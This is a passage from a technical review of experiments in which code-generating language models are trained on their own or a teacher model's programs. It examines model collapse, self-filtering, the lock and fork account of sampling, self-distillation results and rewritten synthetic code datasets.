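Even the 89.8% probably overstates how much of the code worked. In a similar check on 500 programs, reported in an appendix, programs that stopped because an import failed counted as passing. With no filter, 4.0% of programs in round five ran without error and 30.6% failed on an import. With compilation filtering, the figures in round ten were 11.4% and 78.0%. An import may have failed only because the test machine lacked the library, or because the model invented it.

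Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, tested more directly how valid but wrong code affects a model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for one round on APPS, a collection of programming problems, using 1,300 of its own programs alongside reference solutions. Training on programs that passed every test raised pass@1 on new problems from 20.4% to 25.5%. Training on programs with valid syntax that failed at least one test left pass@1 unchanged and lowered pass@8 by about 3 points, a much smaller drop than the losses in Song and colleagues' first round.

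### When a self-filter stops filtering

Song and colleagues prove that a self-filter is equivalent to no filter once the model gives every program it is likely to write for a task the same chance of acceptance, κ. In the reweighting formula, κ then cancels:

p(c|x) × κ / Σ p(c′|x) × κ = p(c|x)

This holds however small κ is.

The theorem describes what happens once the scores are equal, but it doesn't show that repeated training makes them equal. It also applies to external filters, since a compiler that accepts everything a model writes has no effect. In round five, the compilation filter accepted about 90% of Qwen2.5-Coder's candidates, so by this standard it had less effect than a self-filter that rejected three quarters of candidates.

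A companion result gives a condition under which self-filtering is safe. If the model's chance of accepting a program is always within ε of an external filter's, and the external filter accepts at least a share z of the output, the absolute differences in probability between the two filters' training distributions add up to at most 2ε/z. With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5, the distributions assign at most 10% of their probability to different programs. The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every program, including rare ones.

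By round five, Qwen2.5-Coder's judgment of code had little to do with whether the code ran. Of the programs it accepted, 32.0% could execute, slightly less than the 33.4% with no filter. Song and colleagues say that self-scoring became a rubber stamp, with acceptance scores rising while correctness fell. The execution rates are better evidence of this than the rising scores, because the filter keeps the top quarter of programs by rank and would select the same ones if all the scores rose together.

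Self-scoring produced the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, however, it was the worst of the five policies for two of those three, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Using no filter was best on MBPP+ for StarCoder2 and Code Llama. Song and colleagues suggest that self-scoring can improve one visible measure while the model loses broader ability.

Noise may be a simpler explanation. Self-scoring beat the next-best policy on HumanEval+ by only three or four problems, and one round earlier it had not been best for any model. Song and colleagues also deliberately corrupted Qwen2.5-Coder's compilation filter. With the filter intact, the model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score. It kept 4% when they reversed 5% of the filter's decisions, 18% when they reversed 10%, and 26% when they reversed 20%. A filter that is wrong more often should not give a better model,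 so results must vary considerably between runs. All five policies led to decline, but the experiment can't rank them reliably. It also doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that stable training needs external verification, because the external filters it tested did not produce stability.

### The spectral argument about diversity

Song and colleagues also argue mathematically that repeated training narrows what a model writes. They represent programs as embeddings and describe their spread with a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. They then assume that each round changes this spread in the same way, through a fixed matrix A:

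Σₜ₊₁ = A Σₜ Aᵀ, so that Σₜ = Aᵗ Σ₀ (Aᵗ)ᵀ

Any square matrix amounts to a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular directions, and another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are its singular values. The main text treats the t-th power of A as if only the singular values changed, each rising to the power t. This works for symmetric positive semidefinite matrices, where the rotations cancel between rounds, but not in general. Consider

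A = [0 2; 1 0]

which doubles the spread in one direction and swaps the two directions. Its singular values are 2 and 1. If both directions start with a variance of 1, the proposition's formula gives variances of 16 and 1 after two rounds. In reality each direction has doubled once, and both variances are 4. Nothing has become concentrated.

The proof in Appendix F covers only the special case in which A is symmetric positive semidefinite and the initial spread lines up with A's eigenvectors. In that case, variance along the leading eigenvector does grow relative to the rest. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.9, for example, the ratio of the two variances grows by a factor of 2.9 in five rounds. But a growing ratio does not necessarily mean less variety. With eigenvalues of 1.2 and 1, the ratio also grows, although neither direction loses variance. The proof also assumes that every round of retraining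 acts like the same matrix, an approximation that the experiments do not test.

Song and colleagues' results are evidence of declining correctness, but they don't show what happened to diversity. They define a measure of overlap between rounds but report no values for it. The appendices contain no counts of distinct programs, no similarity scores and no pass@k results for k above 1.

### Forgetting or collapse

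A model can also lose ability by training too hard on a narrow set of examples, whoever wrote them, which researchers call forgetting. To separate forgetting from collapse, an experiment needs a control in which the same model trains for equally long on programs written by people. Song and colleagues report no such control in the main text or the appendices, so they cannot attribute the decline to the use of model-written data.

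The timing of the decline suggests that forgetting played a large part. With no filter, more than 60% of the five-round decline came in the first round in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ score fell from 0.582 to 0.267 in that round. Losses from finite sampling should build up more slowly. Training loss was also very low. For unfiltered SantaCoder it was around 0.05 per token, which means the model gave each correct next token a probability of about 95%. The model could have been memorizing its 5,000 examples, though very repetitive examples could have the same effect.

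Imitating its own output should not, in itself, push a model anywhere. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRUM*, show this with a short calculation. Training moves the weights in the direction that makes each sampled program more probable. If the samples follow the model's own probabilities exactly, these pushes cancel on average:

Σ p(c|x) ∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ Σ p(c|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases a quantity fastest. The result holds only at the starting weights. In practice the weights change because the sampling settings favour some programs, a finite sample has chance features, and training passes over that sample many times. The repeated passes can do more damage when there are more training steps.

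Long and colleagues' own experiment is the closest comparison to Song and colleagues' unfiltered runs, but its outcome was very different. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the same model. In each of five rounds, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 MBPP training tasks and trained on all 4,656, right or wrong. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They made one pass over the data, or 291 updates a round, compared with 3,000 steps in Song and colleagues' runs.

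| Round | pass@1 (%) | Distinct correct structures in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.92 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 38.42 | 3.81 |
| 2 | 39.15 | 3.63 |
| 3 | 39.65 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 40.79 | 3.19 |
| 5 | 41.30 | 3.09 |

Correctness on a single attempt rose in every round, while variety fell. The second column counts distinct programs by their syntax trees, ignoring layout and most differences in local variable names. With 64 attempts per task, the number of distinct correct structures fell from 12.8 to 8.5, and the share of tasks solved at least once (pass@64) fell from 72.0% to 70.4%.

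The gain in correctness did not carry over to other problems. On HumanEval+, pass@1 barely changed, and the number of distinct correct structures in 16 attempts rose slightly, from 5.77 to 5.85. On introductory APPS problems, pass@16 fell from 41.5% to 35.5%, and the number of distinct correct structures fell from 2.07 to 1.93. The model may therefore have partly adapted to MBPP's style of question, since the training and test tasks came from the same collection. Long and colleagues also did only one training run. In addition, two programs with different syntax trees can still use the same algorithm.

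The two experiments differ in model version, prompts and training method, so it is unclear from the comparison which difference mattered. The comparison does show that five unfiltered rounds do not always ruin a model of this size.

Sampling settings also affect the results. Long and colleagues generated their data at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, which narrows the output a little each time. When they switched to settings adapted from Zhang and colleagues, with a temperature of 1.5 and a tighter limit on unlikely tokens, the model kept 93% of its distinct structures instead of 77%, but its pass@1 fell from 37.8% to 36.0%.

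### Loops with stricter filters

Selecting programs for correctness is an old idea in self-training. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a loop that sampled 64 programs per iteration for each of 2,342 introductory APPS problems. Song and colleagues left correctness filtering out of their main comparison, and studies with strict external checks report much better results.

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete projects for Godot, a game engine. A project entered the training set only if the engine launched it without an error. In every round, they trained a new set of LoRA weights from the original model on 111 reference projects plus the model's own accepted ones, so damage to the weights could not carry over between rounds as it could in Song and colleagues' experiment.

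On types of game that were absent from training, the share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% before retraining to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% after the first, second and third rounds. Repeating the three rounds with three other random seeds gave an average of 43.7%. The improvement depended on a strict check. A weaker check, which only opened the project and ignored script errors, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of those passed the strict check. One round of training with the weaker check as the filter gave 8.6%, no better than the starting model.

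A project can launch without being the game described in its brief. An AI judge that played no part in training counted the projects that both launched and matched their brief, which rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. The model improved at matching the brief even though the training data was not filtered for it, but this improvement was slower than the improvement in launching. By the end, about two thirds of the projects that launched still did not match their brief.

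In *Formal Disco*, Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) used the strictest kind of check, a verifier that proves a program meets a written specification. They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on programs from Anthropic's Claude models, then added the model's own verified programs to the training pool and retrained it, for up to five rounds in total. By the last round, the model matched or beat Claude at starting, repairing and extending programs in the languages Dafny and Verus.

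Selecting programs with a verifier alone would favor easy ones, so Poesia and colleagues also selected for rarity. They measured four features of each program, such as its pattern of loops and the length of its functions, and trained only on the third of successful examples with the rarest values. Variety on these features mostly rose from round to round and ended higher than in Claude's programs in all but one case. On a feature they did not select for, the form of the logical annotations in Dafny, Claude's programs remained more varied than the trained model's, and human programs were more varied still. Selection can evidently reverse the loss of diversity, at least in the features that developers measure and select for.

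In other experiments, accuracy levels off after the first round, or programs become less varied only on some problems. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student for three rounds on new synthetic questions, with a fixed, larger teacher. Even taking the best result in each round, average accuracy on code rose from 29.0% to 40.5% in the first round and then only to 40.8% and 41.0%. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), a model trained repeatedly on its own attempts at ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Its gains accumulated, and its programs became more alike on puzzles it had solved but stayed varied on those it had not.

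### Human material in the loop

In theory, some fresh human data in every round should prevent collapse, but there is little evidence of this for code. Song and colleagues tried making 5% of each training set fresh, verified examples. The model ended with 18% of its original score, compared with 25% for the same filter without the fresh examples and 36% with no filter. They do not say which model or benchmark they used, or who wrote the examples. Their results vary so much that the fresh data may not have made the decline worse, but it clearly did not prevent it. Each round's training set also replaced the previous one, so the fresh examples never accumulated.

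Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf trained models from scratch over many generations in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023). Fresh real data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Song and colleagues note that the models' outputs were logical expressions, which are easy to check but much simpler than programs.

Repeating the same human data may not help either. To test whether their first-round gain came only from having more examples, Zhou and colleagues replaced the model's 67 accepted projects with 67 exact copies of reference projects. The launch rate fell to 5.6%, below the starting model's 8.8%. The model's new working projects helped more than repeated reference projects did.

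Human code can also guide generation without entering the training set. Long and colleagues use 50 reference solutions from MBPP to find which parts of the model's internal signals matter most for writing them. They weaken the other parts by up to half while the model generates its data, then restore the original weights before training. After five rounds, the model kept 90% of its distinct correct structures, compared with 66% without this method, and its pass@1 was 40.3% compared with 41.5%.

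Poesia and colleagues took the subjects of new programs from human text. They started each program from a README, the file that introduces a software project, chosen at random from a set of 100,000 from GitHub. To test the effect, they had Claude write Dafny programs with and without these files. In samples of 128 programs, the names in the code contained 555 different subject words with READMEs and 151 without READMEs. Without them, Claude mostly wrote textbook data structures, and the most common words were "stack", "reverse", "insert" and "pop".

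## Experiments with one round of training on a model's own unchecked programs

One round of self-training can improve a code model considerably, even when nobody checks the programs it learns from. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Apple had six models each write one program for each of about 10,000 contest problems. They then trained each model on its own programs, right or wrong, and all six got better at solving other contest problems. They call the method simple self-distillation.

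The method requires only problem statements. Zhang and colleagues took 10,168 distinct problems from a public collection and discarded only empty answers and single-line stubs. They fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way, with 32 examples per step. The three "instruct" models, which answer directly, trained for 2,500 steps, or about eight passes over the data. The three "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning first, trained for 300 steps, or about one pass.

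The table gives scores in percent before and after training. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench has 131 problems and version 5 has 374.

| Model | v6 pass@1 | v6 pass@5 | v5 pass@1 | v5 pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 13.5 | 20.8 → 21.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 34.3 → 45.7 | 45.4 → 61.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 45.8 → 54.3 | 58.7 → 70.7 |
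| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 59.6 → 63.1 | 70.3 → 74.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 | 79.8 → 80.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (thinking) | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 70.7 | 83.4 → 82.1 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained most on hard problems, where its v6 pass@1 rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. Some of the other gains are small enough to be partly chance. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's 2.1-point gain on v6 amounts to fewer than three problems. Zhang and colleagues also searched for sampling settings on v6, so those settings may suit its problems particularly well. Four of the six models gained less on v5 than on v6.

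Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves diversity, because pass@5 rose by more than pass@1 for all four Qwen models on v6. The other two models showed the opposite pattern on that version, and GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 fell slightly on v5. A rise in pass@5 is also only weak evidence of greater variety.

Outside programming contests, the results were mixed. On HumanEval's Python problems, no model's score changed by more than two points. The two 30B models stayed roughly stable on mathematics, general knowledge and other code tests, but the smaller models did clearly worse on some of them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a version of HumanEval for shell scripts, and from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the AIME, often because it wrote a block of code instead of giving a number. This is a clear case of drift,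 since training on contest programs changed how the model answered mathematics questions.

### Locks and forks

Long and colleagues' calculation showed that training a model on exact samples of its own output does not change it on average. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and attribute its effect to sampling rules that alter the model's probabilities before it generates the training data.

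Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated its samples at a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Top-k sampling, with a limit of 20 tokens, and nucleus sampling, with a limit of 80%, then removed the least likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the samples teaches the model to reproduce these altered probabilities.

The effect of temperature depends on the position in the program. Zhang and colleagues call a position a lock if only one token is right, such as the value that must follow `if n ==` in a particular function. They call it a fork if several tokens could begin a good solution. For example, the first token of a function's body might start a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature reduces mistakes at locks but makes the model choose the same branch at most forks. Raising it gives more variety at forks but causes mistakes at locks.

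Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 96%, and four wrong tokens have 1% each. At a fork, three good tokens have 44%, 30% and 22%, and four wrong ones again have 1% each.

1. A temperature of 1.6 reduces the right token at the lock to 81%. That is still above the 80% limit, so truncation removes all four wrong tokens and leaves the right one with 100%.
2. At the fork, the same temperature gives the good tokens 36%, 28% and 23%. The first two don't reach 80% together, so all three survive, and the wrong tokens disappear. After rescaling, the good tokens have 41%, 32% and 27%.
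3. If the model learns these probabilities exactly, a user can sample from it at a temperature of 1.1, the setting Zhang and colleagues used to test Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The lock stays at 100%, while the fork becomes slightly more even.

The table compares this with sampling from the original model under the same truncation rule. The recommended temperature for that model is 0.7. A temperature of 1.76 (1.6 × 1.1) gives it the same variety at the fork as the trained model.

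| Model and temperature | Right token at the lock | Good tokens at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.7 | 100% | 63%, 37%, 0% |
| Original, 1.76 | 93% | 40%, 32%, 27% |
| Trained, 1.1 | 100% | 40%, 32%, 27% |

At a temperature of 0.7, the original model never takes the third branch. At 1.76 it does, but one wrong token remains after truncation at the lock. The chance of making no mistakes across 20 such locks is about 24%. The trained model avoids this trade-off.

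### The three parts of the loss

Zhang and colleagues show that the training loss at each position splits into three terms and a constant. Let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation, and q their probabilities in the training samples. M is the total probability that the model in training gives to S, and p is its probabilities within S, rescaled to add up to 1. Applying the training temperature T to p gives p_T. The loss is then

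−log M + (1 − T) × H(p) + T × KL(q ‖ p_T) + constant

- The first term falls as the model moves probability from the discarded tokens to the surviving ones.
- H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, which measures how evenly p is spread. It equals T/(T − 1) × log Σ pᵢ^(1/T). When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so a more even spread lowers the loss.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. This term keeps the model's preferences among the surviving tokens close to those of the original model.

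The total is lowest when M is 1 and p equals q. In the worked example, the first term starts at −log 0.96, or 0.041, at both positions. The other two terms are zero at the lock, where only one token remains. At the fork, learning the new probabilities lowers the sum of those two terms by only about 0.006. So most of the reduction in loss comes from removing the wrong tokens.

A small simulation also points to truncation as the important step. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial task in which success requires getting through a fork and then three locks. With the best temperature for each model, the success rate rose from 8.3% before training to 13.8% after, and the best temperature rose from 0.64 to 2.09. The training temperature was 0.9, which by itself makes the fork less even. The benefit came from removing wrong tokens, which made it safe to use a much higher temperature later. Llama's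 scores also rose despite a training temperature below 1, at 0.8.

Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the most likely tokens held more of the total probability, and raising the temperature added more variety among the tokens that survived truncation. Scores rose alongside these changes, but the measurements don't show that the changes caused the rise.

### Better sampling as an alternative to training

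For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, training raised pass@1 more than tuning the original model's temperature did, though tuning might have achieved the same result if the method mainly changes how the model samples. The original model's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across all the temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried, and the trained model scored 11.8 points above the best setting. The lead was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

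They report no such margins for Llama or GPT-OSS-20B, whose sampling settings also changed between the two tests. For instance, they sampled from the original GPT-OSS-20B without truncation and from the trained version with it, so some of GPT-OSS-20B's gain may come from the new settings.

The temperature search also did not cover a stronger alternative, which is to apply two sampling rules in turn to the original model. The trained model in effect combines two such rules, one learned in training and one applied when a user samples from it. If it learned the first rule exactly, applying both rules to the original model would give identical output without any training. This is true of the artificial task, where the trained model's probabilities are exactly what the first rule gives when applied to the original model's. Zhang and colleagues argue that real training can change locks and forks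 in ways that no single sampling rule can, but they did not test two rules in sequence. Their results rule out ordinary temperature tuning as an explanation but leave open whether training is necessary.

### Training on mostly unusable output

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the programs had to be good by having Qwen3-30B-Instruct write its training data at a temperature of 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Even outputs that began as sensible Python often turned into a jumble of languages partway through. Training on this data still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%.

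Training on data this bad still raised pass@1 by 5.7 points, compared with 12.9 in the main experiment. If the model had improved mainly by imitating correct programs, most of the benefit should have disappeared, because an output with no code in it can't teach the model a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from the change in token probabilities.

The gain is probably overstated. The 48.1% is the best of 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, all scored on the same benchmark. But 62 of the 100 beat the original model, so choosing the best one doesn't explain the whole improvement. At test temperatures of 1.3 and above, the trained model did worse than the original.

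The experiment changed the temperature and truncation along with the quality of the programs, and some of the remaining outputs may have been correct. A cleaner test would keep the sampling rule fixed and compare training on correct programs with training on incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues came close to this in a one-round experiment on APPS, where only training on programs that passed every test raised pass@1. They used a different model and mixed in reference solutions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

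The theory also does not fully explain the gain. Without truncation, a model that learned the altered probabilities exactly would behave like the original model at a higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues accept that changing the sampling settings could match training in this special case. But no temperature they tried raised the original model's score above 43.5%. The rise to 48.1% therefore probably depends on something the theory leaves out, such as the model only partly learning the new probabilities.

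### Filtering with the model's own judgment

*Self-Verified Distillation*, a May 2026 paper from Stanford, found that training a model on its own unchecked programs can lower its coding scores. After Qwen3-4B was trained on its own unfiltered answers to coding questions, its score fell from 45.1% to 43.0% on LiveCodeBench v5 and from 37.5% to 36.4% on v6. The same procedure helped in the other two subjects tested. Unfiltered mathematics answers raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME from 59.3% to 62.3%, and unfiltered science answers raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, from 50.8% to 56.1%.

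The researchers then had the model judge its own answers. They started from 53,125 mathematics questions, 26,041 science questions and 9,168 coding questions, and the model wrote eight candidate answers to each. Every candidate had to pass three checks:

- The model guesses the question from the answer alone, then judges whether its guess matches the real question.
- It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
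- It judges whether the answer solves the question completely.

The model repeated each check five times, and a candidate that failed even once was rejected. The first accepted answer to each question went into the training set. The process used no compiler, test suite or other model.

| Model | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Mean gain, mathematics | Mean gain, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
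| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0 → 11.3 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 → 49.0 | 37.5 → 41.9 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 → 42.8 | 32.4 → 38.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The 8.3-point coding gain reported in the abstract for Qwen3-4B is the sum of its gains on the two benchmarks. The average gain is 4.2 points.

Training with a weak filter did not always improve the model. With four candidates per question and each check done once, the coding scores were 44.8% and 35.2%, both below the original model's. But one candidate per question and three repetitions of each check gave 49.3% and 41.4%, about as good as the setting that used the most computation. The design of the checks also mattered. In mathematics, asking the model five times whether an answer was correct raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three-part filter.

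This is a self-filter, the kind that Song and colleagues warn about. In a single round, however, the judging model doesn't change, so its standard can't decline. The filter may have helped by removing wrong programs. It may also have shifted the training set towards questions the model can easily answer and check, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The settings behind the unfiltered coding result were very different from those in the Apple study, so it is not a failed replication. The Stanford researchers used another version of Qwen3-4B, a temperature of 0.8 and a looser truncation limit of 95%. Under Zhang and colleagues' theory, a temperature below 1 makes forks less even, and a looser limit removes fewer wrong tokens. That could explain the decline, but it is conjecture, since neither team tried both sets of settings on the same model. Llama improved at a temperature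 of 0.8, so a low temperature doesn't always prevent improvement.

### Tests outside Apple

Two later papers ran Apple's method to compare it with their own methods, and found smaller gains. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, applied it to Qwen3.5-4B as a software agent and tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The share it solved rose from 44.2% to 47.0%, a gain of 14 problems, while their own method reached 49.2%. They sampled at temperature 1.0 without truncation, the one case in which Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts no improvement on average. The gain may be partly chance, or training may help in ways the theory doesn't cover.

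In *UniSD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's score rose from 70.8% to 72.4% on MBPP and from 80.5% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where the gain is one problem. It fell from 61.8% to 55.9% on a test of using software tools, and the average over six benchmarks fell by 0.6 points. The researchers always took the most likely token in testing, so any extra variety at forks could not have helped.

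Neither paper is a close replication, since both changed the model and the tasks. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. Together, the papers suggest that the method can help code models a little under other conditions, but they don't confirm a gain as large as Apple's.

### Why one round helped while other models declined

In Song and colleagues' unfiltered runs, SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score had already fallen from 0.171 to 0.092 after the first round, so the number of rounds does not explain the large losses in their experiment. Long and colleagues' model, by contrast, improved over five unfiltered rounds on the type of problem it trained on.

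Apple's method could still reduce diversity if it were repeated for more rounds. Suppose a fork has ten equally good tokens and the model learns each round's probabilities exactly. An 80% truncation limit keeps eight of them in the first round, then seven, six, five and four in the next four rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one round. When Long and colleagues tested similar settings over five rounds, most of the variety survived but pass@1 fell.

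Model strength may affect the result, but small models don't always get worse. Apple's models had 4 to 30 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Song and colleagues used older models with 1.1 to 7 billion. Long and colleagues' model had only 1.5 billion parameters and still improved, as did Qwen3-0.6B with self-verification. Stronger models don't always gain more, either. Apple's thinking models started with higher scores than the Qwen instruct models but mostly gained less.

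The choice of prompts is a plausible explanation, though nobody in these studies tested it directly. Zhang and colleagues trained on contest problems and saw large gains on contest problems but little change on HumanEval, where some scores were already around 95% and had little room to improve. Long and colleagues' gains were also limited to tasks from the same source as their training tasks. Self-training may mainly adapt a model to one type of question, in which case whether it seems to help would depend partly on the benchmark.

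Sampling settings affect the size of the gain. In shorter runs on Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues reached 49.7% with truncation, more than in any run without it. Without truncation, the scores depended mostly on the product of the training and test temperatures and were highest when that product was about 1.2. These tests cover only one model, which improved, so it remains conjecture that different settings would have prevented the declines in Song and colleagues' models.

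Training length is harder to judge. Song and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps per round and Apple trained its instruct models for 2,500, so training for many steps doesn't always cause damage. The best test of repeated passes uses trivia questions rather than code. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions. In the standard version, the model was trained on each answer twice, and truncation removed the least likely tokens.

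Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became much more certain of what it wrote. The entropy of its answers, a measure of its uncertainty, fell by 60% over four rounds. Sumit and colleagues then removed the possible causes one at a time:

| Training procedure | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, with truncation | 79.5% |
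| Two passes, no truncation | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, with truncation | 88.1% |
| One pass, with truncation | 94.4% |
| One pass, no truncation | 100.3% |

The third and fourth procedures used the same number of training steps, so repetition has an effect beyond the total amount of training. The last row, from a single run, agrees with the calculation that exact samples don't push a model in any direction. In this experiment, repeated passes and truncation both narrowed the model's output without making it less accurate. Repeated passes might also have contributed to the loss of correctness in Song and colleagues' code models, but testing that would require varying the number of passes while keeping their models, prompts and sampling settings fixed.

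## Experiments that vary the teacher model, the source code and the variety of the data

In the self-training experiments, the model only had to solve existing problems. Developers who use a separate teacher often have it write the problems too, and these tend to be repetitive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model the complete documentation of a software library with 179 functions and prompted it for training examples. The whole dataset used only 72 of the functions.

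### Seeds, keywords and rewriting

One remedy is to include a different piece of real code in each request. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as OSS-Instruct, using 80,000 snippets of 1 to 15 lines, each from a different public file. Earlier synthetic datasets started from much less material. Code Alpaca began with 21 example tasks, and Evol-Instruct used five fixed rules to make existing tasks harder.

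One of their snippets is a single shell command that runs a script named `makeErrorFile.py` on a test dataset. It becomes a training example in four steps:

1. The researchers put the command into a prompt that asks for a new programming problem and a solution.
2. The teacher writes the problem, which is to create a Python program that generates an error file from a given dataset.
3. It also writes the solution. A function named `generate_error_file` reads the dataset line by line, collects the faulty lines and saves them to a second file.
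4. The researchers remove duplicates and anything that contains known benchmark problems. They keep incomplete solutions, because they believe a model can still learn from them.

The command doesn't show what the original script did, so the teacher model had to guess from the script's name. As with NextCoder's seeds, the human code mainly influences the subject.

Training on about 75,000 such examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model from 34.1% to 55.5% on HumanEval+ and from 45.4% to 52.6% on MBPP+. Wei and colleagues also trained models directly on human code, using functions from public projects paired with their comments, and this made the models worse. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models on their library's source code, pass@1 on tasks that use the library also fell, from 23.4% to 19.8% for a Qwen model and from 15.9% to 5.6% for a Llama model.

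In the tests, the trained model has to write a program that meets a request, and the teacher wrote every example in that form. The people who wrote the public functions and the library were not answering such requests, so these comparisons don't show that human code is worse in itself.

Another way to steer a teacher model is to give it keywords. *CodeEvo* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2025) started from about 5,000 existing problems, each with about three keywords such as "array" or "hash table". One model plans how to combine a problem with some of the keywords, then writes a new problem from the plan. Another model solves it, and the cycle repeats for up to four rounds. In one case, the original problem was to find the next permutation of a list of numbers, and a later version was to do the same for a doubly linked list with repeated values.

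A developer can also have the teacher rewrite existing human-written files instead of inventing problems. The range of subjects then stays close to the original collection's, but the style may change.

### Rewriting compared with filtering

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, measured how much rewriting adds to filtering. They built a dataset named SwallowCode from public Python files in four steps:

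- They removed files that did not compile, which left about 37 million of 41 million.
- They removed files that scored below 7 out of 10 with a linter, which left 24.1 million.
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the rest to follow a style guide, with clearer names, type hints and documentation.
- The same model rewrote the files again so that each could run on its own. It also replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial files into useful examples.

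After each step, they trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were code. Only the code differed between runs. Filtering added about 1 to 2 points on HumanEval and HumanEval+. Rewriting added about 14 points, of which 7 to 9 came from the style step and 5 to 6 from the second rewriting step.

Fujii and colleagues also used the 70-billion-parameter model to score files, and removed those that scored below 6. This improved results by less than a point over the linter. Using the model to rewrite code was far more useful, and needed only 22% more computation than scoring.

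Extra training can't explain the gain, because every run used the same number of tokens and no run repeated a file. A stronger teacher might explain it, since the rewriting model was almost nine times the student's size and the second step relied on it to supply better algorithms. Fujii and colleagues attribute the gain to better data rather than distillation of instruction-following skills, because the dataset contains only code. But a student can learn a teacher's algorithms from code alone. Having the 8-billion-parameter student rewrite its own training data would have separated the two effects.

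The style step also lowered scores on MBPP by about 10 points. Fujii and colleagues traced the drop to function names. MBPP's tests call functions by names that often break Python's conventions, and a model trained on standardized code tends to change those names to follow the conventions, so the calls fail. They dropped MBPP from their evaluation because the mismatch hid the model's ability. This side effect of the training could still cause problems for a programmer whose project has unusual naming rules.

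### CodeAlchemy and raw code at equal training

The largest of these experiments is Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, which IBM researchers released in June 2026. They turned public files in 15 languages into more than 500 billion tokens of synthetic data, plus 350 billion tokens of written reasoning. Most of the text came from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. They used five strategies:

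- CodeEnhance rewrites files of middling quality and adds tests and documentation.
- CodeQA writes short problems in the format of well-known benchmarks, inspired by a source file.
- CodeDev writes requests that a developer might make about a file, such as to debug it, and answers them.
- CodeDialogue extends those exchanges into longer conversations.
- CodeTrace runs programs and records which branches they take and how their variables change.

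Gupta and colleagues compared this data with raw code by continuing to train a 3-billion-parameter model that had already processed 12 trillion tokens. The table gives pass@1 in percent. "Mixture" means a blend of CodeAlchemy data.

| Training data | Tokens | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 100 billion | 25.6 | 46.8 |
| CodeEnhance | 100 billion | 39.6 | 5.0 |
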